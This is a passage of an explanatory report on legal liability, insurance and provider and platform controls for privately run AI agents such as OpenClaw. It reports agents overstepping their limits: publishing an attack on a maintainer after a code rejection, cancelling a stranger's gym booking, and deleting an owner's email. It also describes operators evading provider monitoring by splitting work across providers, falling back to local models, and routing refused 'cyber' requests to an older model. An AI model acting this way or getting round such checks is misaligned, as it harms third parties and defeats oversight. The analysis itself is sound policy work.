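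Article 2(12) exempts most free and open-source AI systems from the Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems that fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules cover AI that interacts directly with people, so a framework that sends WhatsApp messages to its operator's relatives may not be fully exempt. The exemption refers only to AI systems, and the Act has separate rules for companies that release general-purpose models.

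*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and left both exemptions unchanged. It mostly simplifies the rules for companies, but it also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Prosecutors can still treat the same conduct as a crime under national law. A private person who made such images at home would probably face criminal charges rather than penalties under the Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

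An exempt operator can still be sued. Regulators enforce the duties in the AI Act, while national law determines when a careless person owes damages.

Product liability is a bigger worry for the people who write the software, because it is strict. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether people run it on their own machines or use it over the internet. A claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally may need to show only that a defect was likely. Manufacturers also stay liable for security holes they fail to fix, though not when the owner doesn't install the update. But Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

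OpenClaw probably qualifies for this exclusion because a charity publishes it free of charge, and under the directive's preamble a non-profit's supply of free software is in principle not commercial. Hermes Agent is a harder case. Nous Research gives the program away but sells subscriptions that include credit for using models inside it, and a court could decide that the free program is part of that business. If a company hosts OpenClaw for paying customers, that company, rather than the charity, would be liable as a manufacturer for defects in the free code it builds on.

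The same test applies to skills. Someone who sells a skill may be strictly liable for it, while someone who shares one as a hobby is liable only for fault. The maker of a framework is not responsible for a stranger's skill merely because the framework lets users install it. Model providers are the most exposed to liability, since selling access to a model is plainly commercial, but a claimant would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

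These rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier releases stay under a 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software counted as a product.

Even under the new rules, few of the known harms done by private agents would qualify for compensation. The European Union's directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not financial loss alone or invasion of privacy. It would not cover the cases involving Shambaugh's reputation, June Chong's photographs or a place in a gym class. Summer Yue's deleted email comes closest to qualifying, but the directive excludes data used even partly for work and data that the owner can restore from a backup for free.

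Data protection law may fill part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation when somebody harms them by misusing their personal data. It exempts purely personal activity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003, under an earlier version of the law, that publishing details about people on the open internet is not purely personal. A European operator whose agent researched a stranger and published the results could therefore be liable, even if the AI Act gives that operator no duties.

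### The United States prefers lawsuits to rules

The White House wants to rely mainly on lawsuits to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider existing liability law better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate".

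This policy relies on ordinary law that courts developed for human conduct. A person who sues an operator for negligence must prove that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused a loss that courts compensate. Leaving an agent with a live email account unwatched for three days might well be careless, but courts have had little chance to decide what a careful operator does. They are also generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which an agent on the internet will often cause.

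Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages somebody's reputation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1974, private people who sue have had to show at least negligence. Public figures have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An operator who never reads what the agent publishes can't have known that a sentence was false. That is some defence against a public figure, but if a private person sues, the failure to read the posts could itself be negligent. Shambaugh, who had the best-documented complaint, told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he did not consider the post libelous, because its untrue parts were not seriously defamatory.

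An injured person can also sue the developers of a framework or skill for negligence. Free software licences usually disclaim all liability, but the disclaimer doesn't bind a stranger who never accepted the licence. Proving that the developer caused the loss would be harder when the operator chose the settings and supplied the passwords. A developer who wrote a deliberately malicious skill has no such excuse, but the injured person would have to identify them.

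The American debate centres on model developers. Legal experts told Bloomberg it was unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be liable, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable unless they had reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals target developers, so neither would give a hobbyist a new reason to be careful.

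*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains a proposal by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves, according to how dangerous they are and whether somebody is answerable for them. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed resembles a fox, because no single organisation controls every version. Its creator could still be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. A privately run agent ought to count as a dog, since it has an owner. But if the owner is anonymous, a person harmed by the agent is no better off than if it had no owner.

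### China's limits apply to workplaces

China's March 2026 restrictions on OpenClaw in state bodies are workplace rules, so they don't give an injured stranger anyone to sue. Someone seeking damages from a hobbyist would rely on China's Civil Code, which makes people liable for injuries they cause through fault. The code has stricter rules for manufacturers, but it is less certain that free software counts as a product under them.

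The most likely basis for a claim therefore depends on both the defendant and the country:

| Defendant | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fault, under national law; data protection law if the agent publishes personal data | Negligence or defamation | Fault |
| Framework author | Strict liability if commercial, otherwise fault | Negligence, but hard to prove | Fault; product liability uncertain |
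| Skill author | Strict liability if commercial, otherwise fault | Negligence, or intentional harm if the skill is malicious | Fault; product liability uncertain |
| Model developer | Strict liability for a defective product | Unclear, and the subject of two bills | Fault; product liability uncertain |

An injured person can sue the operator in any of the three places. Whether this makes operators careful is as much an economic question as a legal one.

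### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who can't pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because nobody can collect more than that. The victim still loses the other $70,000, but that loss gives the person who might cause it no further reason to be careful.

In his model, a person chooses a level of care x, measured by what it costs them. More care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H. But a strictly liable person whose wealth W is less than H can lose only W, so if they are risk-neutral they minimise x + p(x)W instead. They therefore take too little care, or none if they are poor enough.

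The model is easier to follow with a single precaution. Suppose it costs c and lowers the probability of the harm from p₀ to p₁. Society gains from the precaution if

c < (p₀ − p₁)H

and the operator gains only if

c < q(p₀ − p₁)W

where q is the probability that the victim traces the operator and makes them pay. Shavell assumed that this always happens. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish between a defendant who has no money and one who escapes detection, and for anonymous agents both problems matter.

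Suppose a hobbyist has $50,000 and runs an agent with a 2% chance of doing $1 million of damage over a year, perhaps by wiping a small company's records. Moving the agent to a separate machine with restricted logins would cost $300 in money and time and cut the risk to 0.5%. This would prevent an expected $15,000 of harm (0.015 × $1,000,000), fifty times the cost.

The operator's calculation is different because it depends on q, the chance that victims trace the operator. If they always do, the precaution saves the operator 0.015 × $50,000 = $750, and a self-interested operator will pay for it. If they succeed only one time in five, it saves $150, and the operator won't pay. The break-even value of q is 40%.

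Wealth has as much effect as tracing:

| Operator's wealth | Saving if always traced | Saving if traced one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $150 | $30 |
| $50,000 | $750 | $150 |
| $500,000 | $7,500 | $1,500 |

The richest of these operators buys the $300 precaution even when tracing is poor, but the poorest doesn't, even when tracing is certain. A well-paid engineer therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a student running the same software.

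These figures assume strict liability, but private operators mostly face negligence claims. Under negligence, an operator who takes proper care owes nothing even if the harm still happens. Taking the precaution then removes the whole expected bill, qp₀W, which is $1,000 with certain tracing and $200 if victims succeed one time in five. The operator makes the same choices as before in both cases, but the break-even value of q falls to 30%. The incentive is stronger only if operators know what a court will accept as proper care, and for agents they mostly have to guess.

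*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later response to Shavell, shows that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when precautions cost money instead of effort. Operators' precautions include both kinds, since a separate computer costs money and approving commands takes time.

Negligence liability also does little to discourage people from running a risky agent at all. Even after the precaution, the hobbyist's agent does an average of 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 of harm a year. The precaution adds $300, so society gains only if the agent is worth more than $5,300 a year to its operator. But a careful operator pays only the $300, and so will run an agent worth $400. This weakens the case that liability favours bounded systems, because the safest limit is often to give up some use of the agent, and a person who has met the legal standard of care has no financial reason to do that.

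Operators may be more careful than these sums suggest. Losing $50,000 could ruin a hobbyist, who might reasonably spend far more than $750 to avoid a small chance of it. Shavell's model allows for this aversion to risk. Many operators also don't want to hurt anyone, regardless of what they would have to pay. The calculation covers only the effect of liability, and it assumes that operators estimate their risks correctly, which a beginner with a newly installed agent is unlikely to do.

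### How much a victim can collect, and how often

W in the formula is usually less than an operator owns. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because of the law rather than poverty. State and federal rules protect much of their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings from people who win lawsuits against them, and bankruptcy can cancel what they still owe. A victim may therefore be able to collect much less than $50,000 from a hobbyist with a house and a pension.

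People who cause small harms often avoid liability even when they could easily pay, because the claims are too small for a lawyer to take. American lawyers in injury cases typically take a third of the proceeds, so a claim is worth pursuing only if it is at least three times the expected cost of the case. Gilles estimated twenty years ago that claims below about $5,000 usually fall short of this, and inflation has probably raised that figure since. Small claims courts let people sue without a lawyer, but most victims of small wrongs don't seem to use them.

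If victims can reach $20,000 of an operator's assets, liability therefore works roughly as intended for harms between $5,000 and $20,000. People rarely sue over smaller harms, and the operator pays no more than $20,000 for larger ones. An agent that cost a hundred strangers $300 each would do $30,000 of damage, but a lawyer wouldn't normally take any one of their claims.

Defamation may be an exception. Gilles notes that victims sometimes pay for a lawsuit themselves because they want vindication, and that this may be fairly common in defamation cases. Such a victim might sue even an operator who has no money.

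The value of q depends on whether the victim notices the harm, realises that an agent caused it, finds the operator, proves fault and collects the money. If each of these five steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, then q = 0.7⁵, or about 17%. That is slightly below the one in five at which the hobbyist in the example stopped taking care.

Finding the operator can be the hardest step, as it was for the agent MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that it would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to Google, which would "maybe" lead to the person. He also thought a case lasting a couple of years would be too slow for harm that agents can repeat on a large scale.

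Household errands are easier to trace because an agent that books a class or buys a heater normally uses its operator's name and payment card. Giving an agent its own accounts, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, is a good security habit, but it also makes the operator harder to find and so can lower q.

### Would insurance pay?

An insurer can pay a judgment that the operator can't, which gives a lawyer a reason to take the case. Gilles acknowledges that people with assets, particularly homeowners, usually carry substantial liability insurance. Fortune's *Personal Liability Insurance Explained* reports that many insurance professionals recommend at least $300,000 to $500,000 of cover. With a $500,000 policy, the hobbyist in the example could pay more than half of a $1 million judgment, if the policy applied.

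It is doubtful that home insurance would cover most of what agents do. Fortune lists intentional harm, business-related claims, and libel and slander among the common exclusions. The libel exclusion would rule out cover for a defamatory blog post, and the business exclusion would defeat many claims against freelancers. None of these exclusions applies if an agent accidentally wipes a neighbour's files, but standard American homeowners' policies cover injuries and damage to tangible property, and a court may decide that the loss of files is neither. Cover would be much more likely if an agent connected to the heating started a fire next door, because these policies were written for that kind of damage.

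Some operators also have an umbrella policy, which pays once their home or car insurance reaches its limit. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard American form, revised in 2026, also covers some situations that the underlying policies exclude or don't address. Umbrella policies could therefore fill some of these gaps, but people mainly buy them to protect substantial assets, so the operators who have one are usually those whom liability already deters.

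Insurers' new AI exclusions so far affect mainly businesses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system able to create things such as text or code. That would include the model in an OpenClaw agent. The exclusions attach to commercial general liability policies, so they could remove a freelancer's cover but would not change a hobbyist's household policy.

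Private operators could lose even the uncertain cover they have now if insurers add AI exclusions to household policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using these exclusions until policies came up for renewal. One person interviewed for the article expected "rapid adoption of some version of an AI exclusion in most lines".

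Companies can already buy specialist AI insurance. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes a policy that ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents, bought for losses from hallucinations, unauthorised actions and breaches of data privacy. The policy relies on an assessment against AIUC's standard. It is unclear whether any insurer sells a similar policy to individuals. An assessment that takes four to eight weeks would probably cost far more than a hobbyist would pay for the insurance, and operators can change their agents' settings the day after it ends.

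Insurers would also struggle to set a price because agents leave little record of their actions and behave unpredictably, as the actuary Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Besides Yue's inbox, Li cites an OpenClaw agent that escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. In both cases it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

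Even if insurers offered cover, operators with little money would have good reason to refuse it. In the example, full insurance against a 2% chance of $1 million in damage would cost at least $20,000 a year. An uninsured operator with $50,000 expects to lose at most 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 a year. So $19,000 of the premium, or 95%, would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The $300 precaution lowers the fair premium to $5,000 and the operator's expected loss to $250, which leaves that share at 95%. Shavell shows that, for this reason, even people who dislike risk may rationally go without insurance when they have few assets.

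If a household policy covered agents regardless of how their owners ran them, victims would be compensated, but a careful operator would pay the same premium as a careless one. In Shavell's model, people who must buy full cover take no care if the insurer can't observe what they do. Compulsory insurance for agents would have the same problem unless insurers could check the agents' settings.

### Criminal law and reputation

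A defender of liability could reply that an operator with no savings can still go to prison. Shavell includes criminal penalties among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, but notes that they are costly to impose.

The threat of prison works better against operators who want to do harm than against the accidents that make up most of the known cases. According to Stanciuc, the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody would be liable under today's law. His worry applies more to criminal law than to civil law, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. For example, it would be hard to convict a man of anything if he asked whether his agent could move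 him up a waiting list and then found that it had already cancelled a stranger's booking.

The earlier example shows how likely a conviction would have to be for the operator to take the precaution. When victims traced the operator one time in five, the precaution cost $300 and saved $150, so the operator needs another $150 of incentive. Let F be the amount the operator would pay to avoid a criminal conviction, and r the probability of conviction once the harm has happened. The precaution then saves a further r(p₀ − p₁)F, which exceeds $150 if rF is more than $10,000. For someone who would pay $500,000 to avoid conviction, any chance of conviction above 2% is enough. Prosecutors could plausibly achieve that against people who knowingly let a dangerous agent loose. For an accident, r is close to zero, so the threat adds almost nothing.

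An operator can lose their reputation quickly, without anyone proving intent or hiring a lawyer, and a student has as much reputation to lose as an engineer. But MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name, so the public anger fell on a pseudonym and had little effect on the operator.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the agent also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library, where contributors identified its account within a day and warned the project's mailing list. The account's bad reputation had followed it, but an operator can always open a new account. Someone on the list pointed out that SymPy's AI policy assumed a responsible person behind every contribution, and that with an agent like this "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment to cover such agents, but the project closed it without adopting it, and the question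 was still unresolved in May. Of the six open-source organisations that Manita and Amari compared, only matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM had rules that explicitly covered autonomous agents.

Reputation matters most to people who run agents under their own names, such as freelancers and well-known developers. But liability already gives these people a reason to be careful, because victims can easily find them and many have income or savings worth suing for. An anonymous operator with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, and anonymity also protects them from prosecution and public shame.

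## What power do model providers and platforms have over hobbyists?

A hobbyist who runs an agent on a model through an API is a customer of the company that runs the model, even if victims can't find the hobbyist. The agent sends the company a new request each time it goes through its loop, and the company can raise the price, scan the text for abuse or refuse to answer. A refusal takes effect immediately and doesn't require going to court. The websites and chat services where agents act can also close accounts.

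Model providers used this power against OpenClaw users several times in 2026. They cited computing costs and capacity, not anything the agents had done to other people.

### The subscription dispute

An operator can pay for a model by the token, through an API key, or through a subscription with a flat fee and a usage limit, such as Anthropic's Claude plans at $20 to $200 a month. In early 2026 many operators ran OpenClaw through a Claude subscription because it was much cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites analysts who put the price difference for heavy users at more than fivefold.

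Hobbyists who ran OpenClaw through a Claude subscription may already have been breaking Anthropic's terms. Travis Media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)* quotes terms that reserved subscription logins for Anthropic's own website and its programming agent, Claude Code. The terms banned using the logins in "any other product, tool, or service", but Anthropic would not say clearly whether that included OpenClaw.

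Google acted first, in February, when it cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to its coding platform, Antigravity, including some who paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for other users, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*. "Malicious" seems to have meant heavy use through another company's software, and Mohan acknowledged that some of the people cut off hadn't known they were breaking the terms. One wrote in a Google forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by itself as a fallback. Some users also reported losing their whole Google accounts, though Google said it had blocked only Antigravity. Google later restored the accounts automatically but, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports,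 kept the ban on outside tools.

Anthropic followed on 4 April, when its subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw. Operators who wanted to keep using Claude had to buy extra usage or an API key. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason and said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) dates the change to 5 April and reports that Anthropic offered refunds, discounts and a credit worth one month's fee.

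Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He and an investor had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and got it delayed by a week. The accusation has some force, because subscriptions continued to cover Claude Code, which is also an agent. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes that the change gave Anthropic tighter control over prices, usage limits and profit margins.

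But the capacity problem was real too. Flat-fee pricing depends on most customers using the service only part of the time, while an agent can send requests all night. Cherny also contributed improvements to OpenClaw that let it reuse text the model had already processed, which made it cheaper to run. This suggests that Anthropic did not simply want to kill the product. Limited capacity explains why Anthropic wanted heavy users to pay by the token, and competition probably helps to explain why its own agent kept the flat rate.

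OpenAI made the opposite choice. On 2 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* interprets this as a bet that new subscribers would bring in more revenue than their agents cost to serve.

Later in May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use OpenClaw again, but with a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called this a major reversal. Many customers saw it as a new restriction, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes angry replies from people who said they were leaving for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude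 plan* confirms that outside apps still drew on the ordinary subscription limits, so the flat rate was back ten weeks after the cut-off.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently forbids outside developers to offer Claude logins in their own apps or to store users' login tokens, and says the company may enforce this without notice. It does let people sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a guide to using Claude models, describes a method that fits this rule, in which OpenClaw runs the operator's own copy of Claude Code and lets it handle the login. OpenClaw can also save a subscription token that the operator pastes in, which is harder to reconcile with the ban on storing tokens.

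In October, Anthropic added a monthly allowance for API use. Individual Max subscribers get $100 or $200, depending on their version of the plan, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan get nothing, according to *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*.

OpenAI is also moving towards metering. From December, ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance counted in tokens, and OpenAI has not disclosed the allowance's size (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). OpenClaw runs OpenAI's models through Codex by default, so a busy agent could use up much of the allowance its owner needs for other work.

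The dispute shows that a provider can change the terms for thousands of hobbyists over a weekend. But competition weakens that power, since a rival was welcoming the same customers within a month. A provider that imposed an unpopular safety limit could lose customers in the same way.

### What an idle agent costs

Suppose an agent runs every 30 minutes and sends the model 20,000 tokens of context each time. It sends 48 × 20,000 = 960,000 tokens a day, or 28.8 million in a 30-day month. At $3 per million, which Anthropic charged in April for text sent to its mid-priced Sonnet model, that costs about $86.

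Both numbers have changed. The defaults in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* send the full conversation history, which can mean about 100,000 tokens per wake-up instead of 20,000. Anthropic now charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5, the model OpenClaw's setup selects for new Claude users, $2 for Sonnet 5.5 and $0.10 for Haiku 5.5. The monthly bill for wake-ups alone is then:

| Context sent each time | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
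|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens (full history) | $576 | $288 | $14 |
| 20,000 tokens | $115 | $58 | $3 |
| 5,000 tokens (fresh session) | $29 | $14 | $0.72 |

An operator who keeps the default settings and lets the conversation grow long could pay $576 a month before the agent does anything useful. Haiku's price rises fivefold once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, which would raise the $14 cost to $72.

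The table leaves out the cost of the model's replies, which are short when nothing needs attention. At 200 tokens per wake-up, they would add about $6 a month on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's large discount on recently processed text doesn't apply, because its five-minute cache expires long before the next wake-up. Some installations have no wake-up costs, because OpenClaw now skips the wake-up if it has no private chat in which to reach the owner, as it already did when the agent's checklist was blank.

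Agents that do real work can cost much more. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that one user spent over $400 on Claude in a week and that people have lost $20 overnight to a badly configured heartbeat. The Next Web's figure of $1,000 to $5,000 for a single day must describe an extreme case, because $1,000 buys 250 million input tokens at Opus 5.5's price, enough for 52 days of default wake-ups with a full history.

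### Does price limit autonomy?

Price is the one market constraint that affects hobbyists and companies in much the same way. Axios cites a report that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI token budgets for the whole year by May. Price limits how long an agent can run. On Opus 5.5, an agent that wakes on the default settings with a full history will use up a $100 monthly credit in about five days. Anthropic then refuses requests until the next month's credit arrives, unless the operator has bought more. Because this limit works even if nobody notices a problem, a prepaid balance is a better safeguard than most of the settings in OpenClaw.

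But an operator can cut the bill without restricting the agent. Starting each wake-up in a fresh session saves at least 95% and leaves the agent with the same tools and passwords. It can even remove a safeguard, because a fresh session doesn't contain the earlier conversation. If the owner said "don't delete anything yet" only in the chat, the agent won't see it when it wakes. Summer Yue's agent similarly lost her instruction when OpenClaw shortened a long conversation.

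Operators can also save money by switching to a cheaper model, which doesn't require them to restrict anything. Haiku costs a fortieth as much as Opus for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Whether the agent still behaves well depends on which cheap model the operator picks.

Harmful actions also cost very little. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each with 50,000 tokens of context, to research a stranger and publish an attack. Those million tokens cost $4 on Opus 5.5 at full price, and writing a 1,500-token post adds three cents. Checking facts before publishing would take more calls and cost more, so operators have a small financial reason to prefer a careless agent. They also have no financial reason to approve actions by hand, since waiting for approval uses no tokens.

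### What a provider can see

Usage policies, unlike prices, restrict conduct. Anthropic's policy forbids harassment, fraud and breaking into computers, among other things, and applies to hobbyists as well as banks.

A provider is well placed to enforce such rules because it receives everything the model reads and sees an agent's plans earlier than any insurer or auditor does. In the gym case, the provider's computers would have handled the request to cancel a stranger's reservation before OpenClaw carried it out.

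A model provider cannot see everything an agent does. If a skill contains a program that the agent runs without reading, the provider may see only the command that starts it. The text the provider does see can also be false or ambiguous. For example, cancelling a reservation is harmless if the reservation is the operator's own, and a real booking site can look just like a mock one that a security company built for a test.

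Providers receive too many requests for people to read, so they rely mainly on software to sort them. For example, OpenClaw's guide mentions a category of refusals labelled "cyber" for Sonnet 5.5. The check is meant to prevent harm, but it sorts requests by subject, and a request to probe the operator's own router may look much like a request to probe a neighbour's. When Anthropic refuses a request for this reason, OpenClaw's settings for API keys pass it to the older Sonnet 5, which might answer it.

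MJ Rathbun's operator switched between model providers so that no single company saw everything. Switching in the middle of a conversation hides only some of the work, because the framework also sends the history to the new provider. It can't pass on everything, though. For example, no other model can read Sonnet 5.5's stored reasoning. Splitting the work into separate sessions hides much more, because each provider sees only its own share. If one provider closes the account, the operator can carry on with the other.

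Providers also usually know who is paying, so an operator who is anonymous to a victim may still have given a model provider a name and a payment card. A victim who knew which provider to ask could seek a court order for those details, which would make the operator easier to trace than a throwaway email address would. If the operator uses several providers, it is harder for the victim to know which one to ask first.

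### The rules where agents act

Open-source projects have had to deal with private agents sooner than most. Manita and Amari compared the published rules of six organisations as of early May 2026. They scored each set of rules from 0 to 5 on disclosure of AI use, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and reviewers' workload, for a maximum of 30.

| Organisation | Rule on agents acting without a human | Enforcement | Total |
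|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Forbidden | Left to maintainers | 20 |
| matplotlib | Forbidden | Ban, and a report to GitHub | 18 |
| OpenInfra | None, but AI-written work needs a label | Community norms | 18 |
| SymPy | None, but contributors must understand their code | Community norms | 12 |
| Apache | None, and labels are only recommended | Community norms | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | None | Delegated | 7 |

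The totals are a poor guide to how well a project can deal with an agent like MJ Rathbun. OpenInfra, which supports open-source cloud software, ties with matplotlib largely because it has detailed rules on labels and copyright. For a privately run agent, it matters more whether anyone is accountable for the code. LLVM requires contributors to answer reviewers' questions about their work without going back to the AI. It also reserves beginners' tasks for people, and the code MJ Rathbun offered to matplotlib was for a task of that kind.

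Manita and Amari say other researchers should repeat their scoring before anyone relies on it, and warn that a higher score would not necessarily have prevented an incident. Matplotlib had the strictest enforcement of the six. Its rule kept the agent's code out, but the rejection set off the attack on Shambaugh.

These rules address a real harm, the loss of volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the file-transfer tool curl, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws in February. AI-written reports had pushed submissions to about eight times the normal rate, and none were valid, compared with more than 15% in the past. None of the six organisations sets an automatic limit on submissions, so a volunteer still has to review each one before rejecting it.

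GitHub, where most of this happens, has long required a human to open each account. It allows accounts that only a machine uses if a person accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the machine does. In principle, every agent therefore already has an owner, but an email address is normally enough to open an account, so the owner may be impossible to identify. Manita and Amari suggest that platforms verify agents' identities and add autonomous agents as a category in abuse reports. Verification would help victims most if it identified the operator as well as confirming that the account belonged to a machine.

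Messaging services had rules for bots long before OpenClaw. Discord forbids people to automate ordinary user accounts and offers separate, labeled bot accounts. A Telegram bot can't message a stranger privately until that person writes to it. This restriction protects outsiders directly, and Telegram's software enforces it regardless of the agent's instructions.

WhatsApp's terms forbid automated and bulk messages from personal accounts. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp as a linked device, just as the owner's laptop would. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading the messages, so it has to look for unusual patterns and wait for complaints. An agent that answers a brother's question about an iPad will probably go unnoticed, but one that writes to hundreds of strangers may get its owner's account banned.

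The threat of losing an account can deter people who have no money to lose in a lawsuit. A student with no savings may still depend on a phone number that all their friends use, or on an account that holds ten years of email. The threat is much weaker if the agent uses its own accounts instead of the person's.

Hobbyists will feel the pressure of price and subscription terms every month, but these depend only on how many tokens the agent uses and through which program. They would not have stopped the gym cancellation, which would have cost a few cents. Usage policies and platform rules target harm, but most of them depend on somebody recognising it in time. The gym's website could have reliably blocked the cancellation by checking whose reservation it was.

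## What changes when the model runs on the operator's own hardware?

An operator who runs an open-weight model at home has no model provider. The only terms to obey are those of the model's licence, and no company receives the agent's requests, charges by the token or can close the operator's account. Nobody, including the developer, can recall an open model after people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

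The provider's safety checks disappear too. OpenClaw's setup guide *Local models* warns that such models "skip provider-side filters". A person harmed by the agent also has no provider that could identify the operator, and the only records may be on the operator's own disk.

The operator still has to buy a computer, pay for electricity and get the software working. The agent keeps the abilities and habits the developer trained into the model unless somebody changes them. Websites and chat services can still ban its accounts, and people it harms can still sue.

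### Three places to run the same model

A self-hosted agent can use a model that runs elsewhere. Hermes Agent, for example, runs on the operator's machine, but Nous Research's paid plans connect it to more than 300 hosted models. An operator can also run an open-weight model on a rented server, or use it through a third-party API, where a company other than the model's developer runs it and charges by the token.

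| Lever | Home computer | Rented server | Third-party API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The model's licence only | The server company's terms | The host's terms |
| Monitoring | None | The company sees traffic, but rarely what the model writes | The host receives every request |
| Account ban | Nothing to ban | Stops this server | Stops access through this host |
| Price | Hardware and electricity | By the hour, busy or idle | By the token |
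| Withdrawing the model | Impossible | Impossible once the operator has a copy | The host can drop it, but others may offer it |
| The developer's training | Stays until somebody alters the model | The same | Stays unless the host offers an altered version |

A third-party host can see as much as Anthropic or OpenAI would. But if several hosts sell the same model, an operator banned by one can move to another, and the agent will work as before. A ban by a company that rents out servers is similarly weak, because the operator can copy the files to another company's machine.

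Operators can also combine local and hosted models. OpenClaw's guide gives settings for an agent that uses Claude first, and OpenClaw switches to a local model when the provider returns an error. If Anthropic closed the operator's account, the agent would probably keep running on the local model. In another setup, the operator's hardware handles short requests and only long ones go to a provider, so the provider sees only part of the agent's work.

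### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, the paper found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

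Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had forecast that open models would reach the frontier on the day Raschka took these measurements.

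The lag is longer by other measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of task a model can do. If the lag is L and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every D months, then the ratio between the two is

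r = 2^(L/D)

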